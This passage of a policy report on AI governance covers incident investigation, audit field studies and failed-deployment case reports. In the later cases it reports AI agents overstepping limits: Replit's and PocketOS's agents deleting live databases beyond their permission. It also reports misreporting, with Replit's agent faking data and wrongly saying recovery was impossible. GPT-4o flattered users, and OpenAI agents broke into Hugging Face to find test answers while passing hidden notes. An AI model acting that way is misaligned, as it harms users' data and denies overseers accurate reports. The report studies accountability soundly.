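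*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators have enough to work with. Investigators should also examine the decisions people made. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that an inquiry into why an agent went "rogue" may help the company defend itself by diverting attention from management. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, similarly wants Congress to look for systemic failures.

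Proposals differ more on whether the investigator should be able to order changes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* would give one government agency the power to obtain all the necessary information and make companies adopt its recommendations. That would avoid the NTSB's difficulty with the FAA. But *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for keeping investigators separate from both companies and regulators, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An agency that wrote the safety rules might also be slow to conclude that its own rules caused an accident, whereas the NTSB could openly criticise the FAA. GovAI suggests a middle way, in which developers must plan how to fix a failure and someone checks that they have fixed it.

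Another dispute concerns protection from lawsuits and penalties. *Beyond Training* reports the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. OpenAI's situation shows why companies might want this. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into its incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and some of these bodies can take companies to court.

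However, protection can weaken victims' claims. After an airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, victims and their families wanted to use the NTSB's report to support claims for injuries and punitive damages. General Electric and United Airlines asked the court to exclude it, according to *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The report weighed competing explanations of the crash, an analysis that would be expensive for victims' own experts to repeat.

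Protecting testimony too could do more damage than protecting only the final report. Suppose an engineer tells an investigator that her team switched off the approval step in the database agent that deleted the hospital records. If the patients have to prove negligence, her statement may be their best evidence. Even under strict liability, they would need the logs to show that the agent caused their injuries. Any protection should therefore leave the logs open to them and allow their lawyers to question the engineer directly.

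Near misses are the easiest place to start, because a promise not to punish the reporter takes little away from victims when nobody has been hurt. GovAI recommends trial schemes to protect companies that report early and candidly. They couldn't just copy the rules for aircraft pilots, though. A developer with millions of users probably won't go five years without a violation, as a pilot may. A company could also file reports routinely just to gain protection.

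## Field studies of AI governance inside companies

Investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong, so researchers who want to see how a company ordinarily governs its AI have to be there already. The drug company AstraZeneca let two researchers observe it for a year. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes how the company prepared for an audit of its use of AI and what happened during the audit.

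### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca had about 76,000 employees and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published ethics principles under which its AI should be secure, explainable, fair, accountable and subject to human oversight. It then wrote an online playbook for staff and a compliance document that broke the principles into more specific commitments. It also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses. Each business area could design its own AI governance as long as it followed the principles.

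An outside professional services firm carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it. The study does not name the firm because of a confidentiality agreement. The auditors measured the company against its own principles and reported to its own decision-makers, so in Bovens's terms the forum was inside the company. They first examined how AstraZeneca governed AI across the company and then looked closely at chosen projects. In both parts they interviewed staff and read documents. They did not test any AI system or review its code, data or outputs in detail.

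Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings over 12 months, read working papers and interviewed 18 people, some of them several times. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university administered the money and the authors describe their work as independent. The funding is a reason for more caution about the study's favourable conclusions than about its many unfavourable ones.

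### What the audit can teach lawmakers

Staff at AstraZeneca disagreed about which systems counted as AI. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to well-established methods. One manager said the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. The company responded by giving examples of what its rules covered. They applied to an automated test that sorted patients into groups for a clinical trial, but not to an ordinary statistical test in data analysis.

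Examples help a developer decide whether the rules apply to her project, but they don't give the company a list of all its AI systems. AstraZeneca had no such list, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and select the projects to examine. Managers could have hidden their worst projects, though nothing in the study suggests they did, and they may not have known about some of them.

If a law requires audits but not an inventory of AI systems, the audited company can choose which systems are audited. Lawmakers could require companies to list their AI systems and let the auditor choose from the list, partly at random. The auditor would also need to check the list, for example against the company's software purchases.

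The problem remained in 2025. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes an assessment in which the company again chose which AI uses to examine. In *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), an interviewee from a multinational group said the group had to start by mapping which AI systems it had. Another interviewee said that, with the EU AI Act coming, audit firms were starting to ask for a list of every application that used AI.

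AstraZeneca's business areas also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, whereas commercial staff thought of financial losses and broken contracts. Two departments could easily have rated the same system differently, which matters because the company applied stricter governance to systems with higher risk ratings. The EU AI Act avoids some of this inconsistency by listing high-risk uses. A law that leaves the rating to companies should at least specify whose losses they must consider.

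AstraZeneca took over six months to write its principles and another year to spread them through the company. Even during the audit, parts of the company did not know that the compliance document existed. An auditor who read only the document would have missed this. Auditors could easily check for this problem by asking randomly chosen developers which rules apply to their current project. The slow pace also suggests that companies given six months to comply with a law would mostly produce documents.

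The auditors also had trouble getting information held by outside suppliers. When they asked what data had trained one system, an employee replied that only the outside partner knew, and that the partner had not given the employee access. If a company's rules are easier to enforce on systems it builds itself, staff have a reason to buy risky systems rather than build them. Mökander and Floridi recommend writing the requirements for in-house systems into purchasing contracts. This may work for a company with AstraZeneca's bargaining power, but the travel insurer has to accept its developer's standard terms. For smaller deployers, the law would have to require suppliers to answer an auditor's questions.

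Some employees were surprised that the auditors tested nothing. One said the questions covered only basic assumptions and whether documents were complete, and did not see what this had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it exposes fewer trade secrets and can improve systems the company has not built yet. But they accept that it can't establish what effects a changing AI system has over time. In the case of AstraZeneca's software for sorting reports of side effects, such an audit could confirm that the developers had documented their choices, but not that the software put the most dangerous reactions first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly concludes that an auditor can't verify a frontier developer's filters and security by examining governance alone.

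The auditors preferred open questions to yes-or-no checklists, and one of them said that the richest information came from follow-up questions. This is probably true, but relying on follow-up questions makes audits harder to compare, since another auditor would ask different ones. Lawmakers could require a short set of standard questions and leave the rest of the interview to the auditor.

Even this fairly light audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. In addition, about four people had worked full-time on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company of AstraZeneca's size can spare that much staff time, but a firm with 50 employees would struggle to.

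The audit had some effect before the auditors reported anything, because managers knew it was coming. They talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures to show that they were following them. One interviewee worried that staff were concentrating on the audit instead of on doing the right thing. A regulator could use this effect by announcing the date of an audit well in advance but not which projects the auditor will examine, so that managers have to prepare all of them.

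### Interviews with AI ethics staff

Three other research teams interviewed people from many organisations. They finished by the end of 2023, before the EU AI Act or SB 53 became law, so their findings come from a time when most AI governance was voluntary.

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of them in industry and the others in government, universities and non-profits. Eight of the 17 said their organisation had a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards, all in health or finance, could stop a system from going into use. The other three, including the only one at a technology organisation, had no decision-making power.

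The boards also varied in what they reviewed and how quickly. In finance, they examined every model, and one interviewee said that low-risk models could get approval almost at once. A health organisation could take more than a year to approve a system that would work with patient records. Some other boards looked only at documents, or only at systems that developers chose to bring to them. Any of these arrangements could satisfy a law that merely required companies to have a review board. The law would also need to specify which systems the board must see and whether managers can overrule it.

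No interviewee could give a clear threshold for calling a board successful. Some boards counted reviews or registered tools, and one interviewee pointed to the lack of public failures. But a board that approved everything could report as many reviews as one that rejected half of what it saw. Counting the faults each board found before release, and how many the developers then fixed, would be more informative. Two interviewees wanted to track something like the first number.

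Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied why good intentions at technology companies often had little effect. Most of their 25 interviews were with current or former AI ethics workers, and four were with machine learning staff in other roles. Colleagues generally welcomed the ethics workers' aims, but product managers, who controlled the time and money, resisted changes that would delay a launch. Many teams asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive.

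Companies also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, but the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. An intern at one large company had to show that a safeguard would save more money than it cost, and never saw anyone find evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on.

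Because ethics workers had little formal power, they had to raise concerns at their own risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day without any protection. California's newer whistleblower protections would not cover most people in his position.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring rarely interfered with product teams' plans, while fixes often did. One scientist joined a major project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

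These procedures still made some difference. Where companies required an ethics review before release, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms in advance. Senior leaders sometimes questioned whether a team had picked favourable data, and reviewers could insist on essential changes before launch. Companies without a required review often had information that nobody with power had to act on. A required review at least put that information in front of someone who could act on it.

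Ethics staff tried to persuade product teams by arguing that a change would help the company comply with regulation or improve the product. These arguments often worked, but problems that could not be framed in either way rarely got priority. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". Staff at the travel insurer, for example, could probably get the chatbot's wrong answers fixed, since wrong answers make it a worse product. If customers with poor English receive shorter and less useful answers, staff would find it harder to get that fixed when most customers are satisfied and no law forbids the disparity.

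Legislators therefore influence what ethics staff can achieve inside a company, even without inspecting it. A new legal duty gives staff an argument that product managers have to take seriously. It may also draw money and attention away from harms the law doesn't cover. The Illinois Act, for example, should strengthen the position of staff who work on catastrophic risk at large developers, but not of those who work on smaller harms.

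The interviews may be out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which reviews 161 studies from six years, finds meaningful progress, but also finds that staff still get limited training and uneven support from their organisations, and lack help that fits their daily work. More companies may have review procedures than in 2023, but the weak support that Ali and colleagues described persists.

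### What companies publish about themselves

Large companies, including BMW, Google, IBM and Microsoft, have published principles for AI. Technology companies also release tools for checking fairness and write blog posts about problems they have fixed. These accounts can be accurate but misleading. For example, AstraZeneca's website could truthfully list its principles in 2021 even though some of its departments had not heard of the document that put them into practice. Hadley and colleagues found that organisations outside government generally kept their detailed AI policies internal. They also note that some large technology companies announced responsible AI teams with fanfare and later dismantled them.

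Managers can be too optimistic even in private. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A published account would be more useful if it gave the number of AI systems the company had, how many it had reviewed, and how many it had changed or stopped as a result. Outsiders could then at least ask, for example, why a company with 300 systems had never stopped one.

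### Singapore's testing pilot

AstraZeneca's auditors examined procedures but did not test any systems. A pilot in Singapore tested AI systems instead. Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, brought together 17 organisations that built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. The pilot covered companies like the travel insurer, and the testers examined whole applications rather than only the underlying models.

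According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), nearly all the applications tested were already in use, some by a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. In twelve cases a person was involved in the application's work, for instance by reviewing its output. Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and the testers found ways to measure some of them.

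| Deployer | Application | A risk it tested | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport | Chatbot for the public | Refusing reasonable questions | The share of refused questions that it should have answered |
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Whether facts and advice matched an expert's answers |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Differences in results by sex and race |
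| Synapxe | Health information chatbot | Harmful content | How well it blocked requests that its policy forbade |
| Tookitaki | Assistant for money-laundering checks | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates, names and key instructions were present and correct |

Participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests. They had long lists of possible risks, few precedents, and no obvious way to score free text. For example, a standard measure of summary quality might give every fact equal weight, but a summary of a colonoscopy report that leaves out the number of polyps could be useless however good the rest is. The testers at Changi General Hospital therefore also checked the individual facts the system extracted, and used the official medical guideline to work out what advice should follow from them. This made it easier to find where an error had started.

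Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. The hospital had old patient records, but experts had to annotate them again before the testers could use them. In five projects, concerns about confidentiality, privacy or security restricted access to data, instructions and sometimes the application itself. Three projects had trouble repeating their results, because an application could answer the same question differently each time.

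Many of the projects took only 50 to 100 hours of work, and most testers used a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot gets one answer in 100 wrong, 300 randomly chosen questions have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the chance is only 3%. Under the same assumptions, catching such a rare fault with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 questions, not the roughly 10,000 that Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimated in the report. With 10,000 questions, the chance is only 63%. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations could pass a test of a few hundred questions and still give dangerous answers to about 100 people over a million conversations a year.

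The organisers did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, and it suited a project about how to test. But lawmakers can't learn from the report how many of the 17 applications had serious faults, or whether the deployers fixed them. Letting deployers choose which risks to test for also made sense in a voluntary pilot. Under a legal duty, a company could use that choice to avoid testing for the fault it most feared, which is the same problem as letting the business choose the projects at AstraZeneca.

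AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants asked for accreditation of testers and for common standards, so that two testers who examined the same system would reach the same result. Until such standards exist, a regulator can't easily tell whether a good result reflects a safe product or an easy test. The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes projects of up to three months, each ending in a published case study or report. The programme does not give regulatory approval.

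### Who took part, and what nobody measured

AstraZeneca and the Singapore deployers all agreed to let outsiders look at their AI. A company that knows its governance is poor is less likely to agree, so these companies may well be better governed than most. Yet AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI, which makes it close to one of Flyvbjerg's critical cases, and many other companies of its size probably lacked an inventory too. The same inference does not apply to small companies, because AstraZeneca's size and independent departments were part of the reason it had no inventory, and a firm with three AI tools could list them quickly.

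The interview studies have a different bias. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated or unusually committed to the work. Hadley and colleagues deliberately looked for people likely to take part in responsible AI work. Eight of their 17 interviewees had a review board, but that doesn't mean about half of all organisations have one.

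None of these studies measured whether AI governance prevented any harm. Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the difficulties of an audit rather than its effect on AI systems. The interviewers recorded what people remembered and believed, and the Singapore organisers left the test results with the participants. A company could produce better evidence by introducing a review board in some departments a year before others and comparing how many serious errors customers or staff later found in each group. It would have to look equally hard for errors in both groups, because a department with a new review board might report more errors only because it had started looking for them.

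## Case reports of failed deployments

AstraZeneca and the Singapore deployers invited outsiders to examine their AI, but Cruise, Rite Aid, Epic Systems and Replit became case studies only after regulators, journalists, researchers or a customer found serious faults in systems already in use.

### Cruise: an incomplete accident report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and drove off. The impact threw the woman in front of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her, then stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

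In its public account of the crash, Cruise said the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the later investigation, points out that the software allowed the car to move up to 100 feet. The car stopped sooner only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the software registered as a faulty sensor.

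Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what its staff had known and what they had told regulators. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) published, an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved again after the collision and that he believed the woman was underneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed any officials.

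Cruise's staff planned to show officials a 45-second video and wait for questions. According to notes of a preparatory meeting that morning, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement, when it dragged the woman, the "biggest issue candidly". When staff then met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, the video kept freezing or going blank, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Much the same happened an hour later with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars. In the afternoon the video played properly for a group of city officials, who soon asked whether the car had moved with the woman under it.

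NHTSA also required a written report within a day, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it to lawyers who did, but nobody added the dragging. On 11 October he filed a second report stating that there were no updates, although Forbes had reported the dragging five days earlier. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in a required report on 3 November. GM had urged Cruise to do so.

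By then the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency and, on 24 October, suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped its driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). The injured woman received a settlement of $8 million, according to SFist (2024). The penalties for poor disclosure totalled about a quarter of that. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than the penalties or the settlement. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce that December, and GM stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

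Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, prosecutors announced that Cruise had admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what any individual intended. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Its report rests on dated messages, so it is strong evidence of who knew what and when, but weaker evidence of motives.

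A reporting rule applied and produced information, though mostly by accident. The written report omitted the dragging, which was the most important fact, but Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video an hour earlier, and the agency's staff noticed it when they watched. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, and the DMV acted eight days later. This was too late to help the woman, but it took cars with the same fault off the road. That could have happened sooner. Luu's notes record that Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet, and that the chief executive and chief operating officer said no.

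NHTSA's form already asked what happened after the crash, so a better form would not have solved the problem. Lawmakers could require companies to submit the raw evidence with their own description, and require a senior manager who knows the facts to sign the report. For an AI agent, the equivalent of Cruise's video would be its command log. Luu thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If he is right, regulators should expect similar gaps in the first incident reports from AI developers.

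### Rite Aid: nobody counted the false alarms

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The system compared customers' faces with pictures of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, and alerted staff when it found a match.

Rite Aid's facial recognition system used tens of thousands of pictures, many of them of poor quality, according to Security Magazine's report on the government's complaint. The pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) that the system wrongly flagged women and people of colour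 in particular. Staff who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft in front of their families.

A system like this needs monitoring even if it seems accurate, because most of its alerts can still be wrong. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is in the database, and the system recognises 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 customers, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. About 11 in 12 alerts would be wrong, although the system would have classified 99% of customers correctly.

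Rite Aid was badly placed to notice its facial recognition system's errors. *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the company for using the system without assessing its accuracy or bias, and without training the employees who acted on the matches. Yet some of the errors would have been easy to find. A weekly count of alerts per picture would have revealed that the system flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the United States. Staff could also have recorded whether each person they stopped was the one in the picture.

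The public learned about Rite Aid's facial recognition programme from Reuters in July 2020. Rite Aid told the news agency that it had stopped using the software. More than three years later, the company settled with the FTC and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Rite Aid must also set up a monitoring programme if it later uses such systems for certain purposes. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the FTC's allegations, and because it settled, no court tested them.

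A general rule against unfair business practices applied to Rite Aid throughout, but it did not require the company to report anything, so it produced no information while the system was running. A 2010 FTC settlement required independent audits every two years, but only of the company's data security. An auditor could therefore have confirmed that Rite Aid stored its pictures safely without checking how often they led staff to the wrong person. The FTC eventually acted on what it learned, but the system was already off, so the ban could only stop Rite Aid from using it again. The ban no longer has even that effect, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025.

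The Rite Aid case supports a duty on deployers to measure a system's errors in use and to stop using it when there are too many. The vendor could not have measured the errors alone, since only Rite Aid's staff saw whom they had stopped. The EU AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems, which would include many uses of facial recognition, but legislators have postponed that duty until at least December 2027.

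### Epic's sepsis predictor: good figures, poor warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. More than half of US hospitals used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

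Epic had reported that its sepsis prediction model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of prediction. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the model scored 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

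The model's alerts would have been of little use to doctors. At an alert threshold of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two-thirds. Doctors gave most of the other 843 patients timely antibiotics anyway, which left 183 whom an alert might have helped.

One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributed the difference between Epic's figures and his team's to the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on hospital billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient had sepsis. The timing matters because a risk score that rises after doctors have started treatment may count as a success in the statistics but comes too late to warn them.

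Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, arguing that it didn't account for the tuning hospitals have to do before using the model. This is a fair point about how the model might perform at its best, but it also means that a hospital can't assume it will get the advertised performance.

The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities later found support for that advice. The original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, so a hospital can't rely on Michigan's test of the model either.

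No rule required the Michigan study. It happened because the hospital had researchers with the data and the interest to do it. Epic later changed the model, but it is unknown whether patients benefited. Wong and colleagues measured predictions rather than deaths, so they did not show that the model had harmed anyone, and the revised version needed new tests.

Lawmakers could require hospitals to check such a model on their own patients before relying on it. The check could be smaller than Michigan's, since at the same rate of sepsis about 1,500 stays would include 100 cases. If the model caught 33 of them, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true share of cases it catches was between about 24% and 42%, precise enough to reject a tool meant to catch most cases. A small hospital would still need someone to review the records, so the law might let several similar hospitals share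 the work.

### Replit and PocketOS: agents with too much access

The invented AI agent that deleted the travel insurer's claims has real counterparts. Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. He told the agent not to change any code, but it deleted his live database and fabricated data, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

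Lemkin discovered the deletion and posted about it on X. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and a post-mortem. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

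Lemkin's instruction could not protect the database because it was only text, and the agent was still able to delete live data. Separating the databases is a better safeguard because it works even when the agent misreads or ignores an instruction.

Nine months later, in April 2026, a similar failure occurred at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, in nine seconds.

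The token turned out to work on live data as well as test data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that Railway's system did not require confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data, so a single command deleted both. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and PocketOS had to start rebuilding its records by hand.

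Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model. The design was clearly dangerous, but he also had a reason to stress it because his own company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution, because some of the details came from the chatbot. An agent's explanation of its own actions can be wrong, as Lemkin found when he tried to restore his data. Investigators therefore need logs that the agent can't alter.

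PocketOS eventually got its data back, but the OECD's public incident monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" in both cases. The second entry is the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Someone has to correct such entries as the facts change.

No incident reporting law appears to have covered either event, for the same reasons as with the invented agent. The information became public because two founders chose to publish it. Replit could act on it and did, which should make a repeat on its own platform less likely. But Replit's changes did not protect PocketOS, which depended on other suppliers.

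This weakens the case for near-miss reporting a little, because Lemkin's story was already in the news and another report would not have made it much better known. But nobody turned the story into a specific check for other companies. An authority that received such reports could ask every supplier of coding agents and cloud storage whether an agent with a test credential can delete live data, and whether the backups would survive. An auditor or insurer could then test the answers.

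### The cases against the three mechanisms

The table compares what audits, reporting and liability did in each case. Audits would look ineffective in any collection of failures, because the collection would exclude systems that auditors had fixed in time.

| Case | Audits | Incident reporting | Liability and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Absent before the crash; the company hired investigators afterwards | Failed in writing, although the video informed NHTSA | Acted: $8 million settlement, about $2.1 million in penalties and suspended permits |
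| Rite Aid | Absent for accuracy; required audits covered only data security | Absent; Reuters revealed the system | Acted late: a five-year ban, more than three years after the system's last use |
| Epic's sepsis predictor | Acted, but only as voluntary research by one hospital's staff | Absent | Absent; Epic revised the model after public criticism |
| Replit and PocketOS | Absent | Absent as a legal duty; the founders went public | Absent in the known record, apart from Replit's voluntary refund |

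## Case reports from frontier AI developers

The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because it had its own patients' records, and NHTSA could see what Cruise had left out because it had the video. Outsiders rarely have comparable evidence about frontier AI systems, because the developers keep the logs, the test results and sometimes the models themselves. Most of what the public knows about the next four cases comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, or from testers and reviewers they gave access to.

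### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

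The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem on 2 May, which Willison (2025) compared to a good account of a technical outage.

OpenAI explains in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that an update combines many small changes that staff have tested separately. Each change in the sycophantic update had looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

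Before the release, automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It put the good results ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

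The user trial was a poor check on this fault. People often like flattery, and the trial counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had been trained to earn, so a high score was likely whether or not the model had improved. A law that only required developers to test new models on users before release would have made no difference.

No outside rule required OpenAI to test for sycophancy, but its own release process produced a warning. The people who could act on it considered the warning and released the update anyway. Ethics staff at other technology companies had described the same problem to Ali and colleagues, saying that concerns not supported by numbers tend to be overruled. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release because of the reaction to it.

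In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but only OpenAI knows whether testers' doubts have since stopped any launches, though a regulator could ask how many. OpenAI also left out how many testers had doubts about the update, who decided to go ahead, and whether the update harmed anyone.

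### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a test they were taking of their hacking ability. They gained access to some of the platform's internal data and four private collections of code. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the activity came from the research model. No customer was using the models in this test, so the harm came from OpenAI's internal use of them.

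The public learned about the intrusion in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which did not know whose it was | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Early August | The agents had been leaving one another notes for months | OpenAI's executives |
| Late August | OpenAI had missed warning signs since May | OpenAI, in a technical report |

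Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew that another AI company, OpenAI, was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cover the August disclosures.

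Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face wrote about it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, Smith reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*.

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report supports Reuters on the main point. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the platform only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate what its agents were doing on its own network. On 20 July, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face, it connected the agents to the attack.

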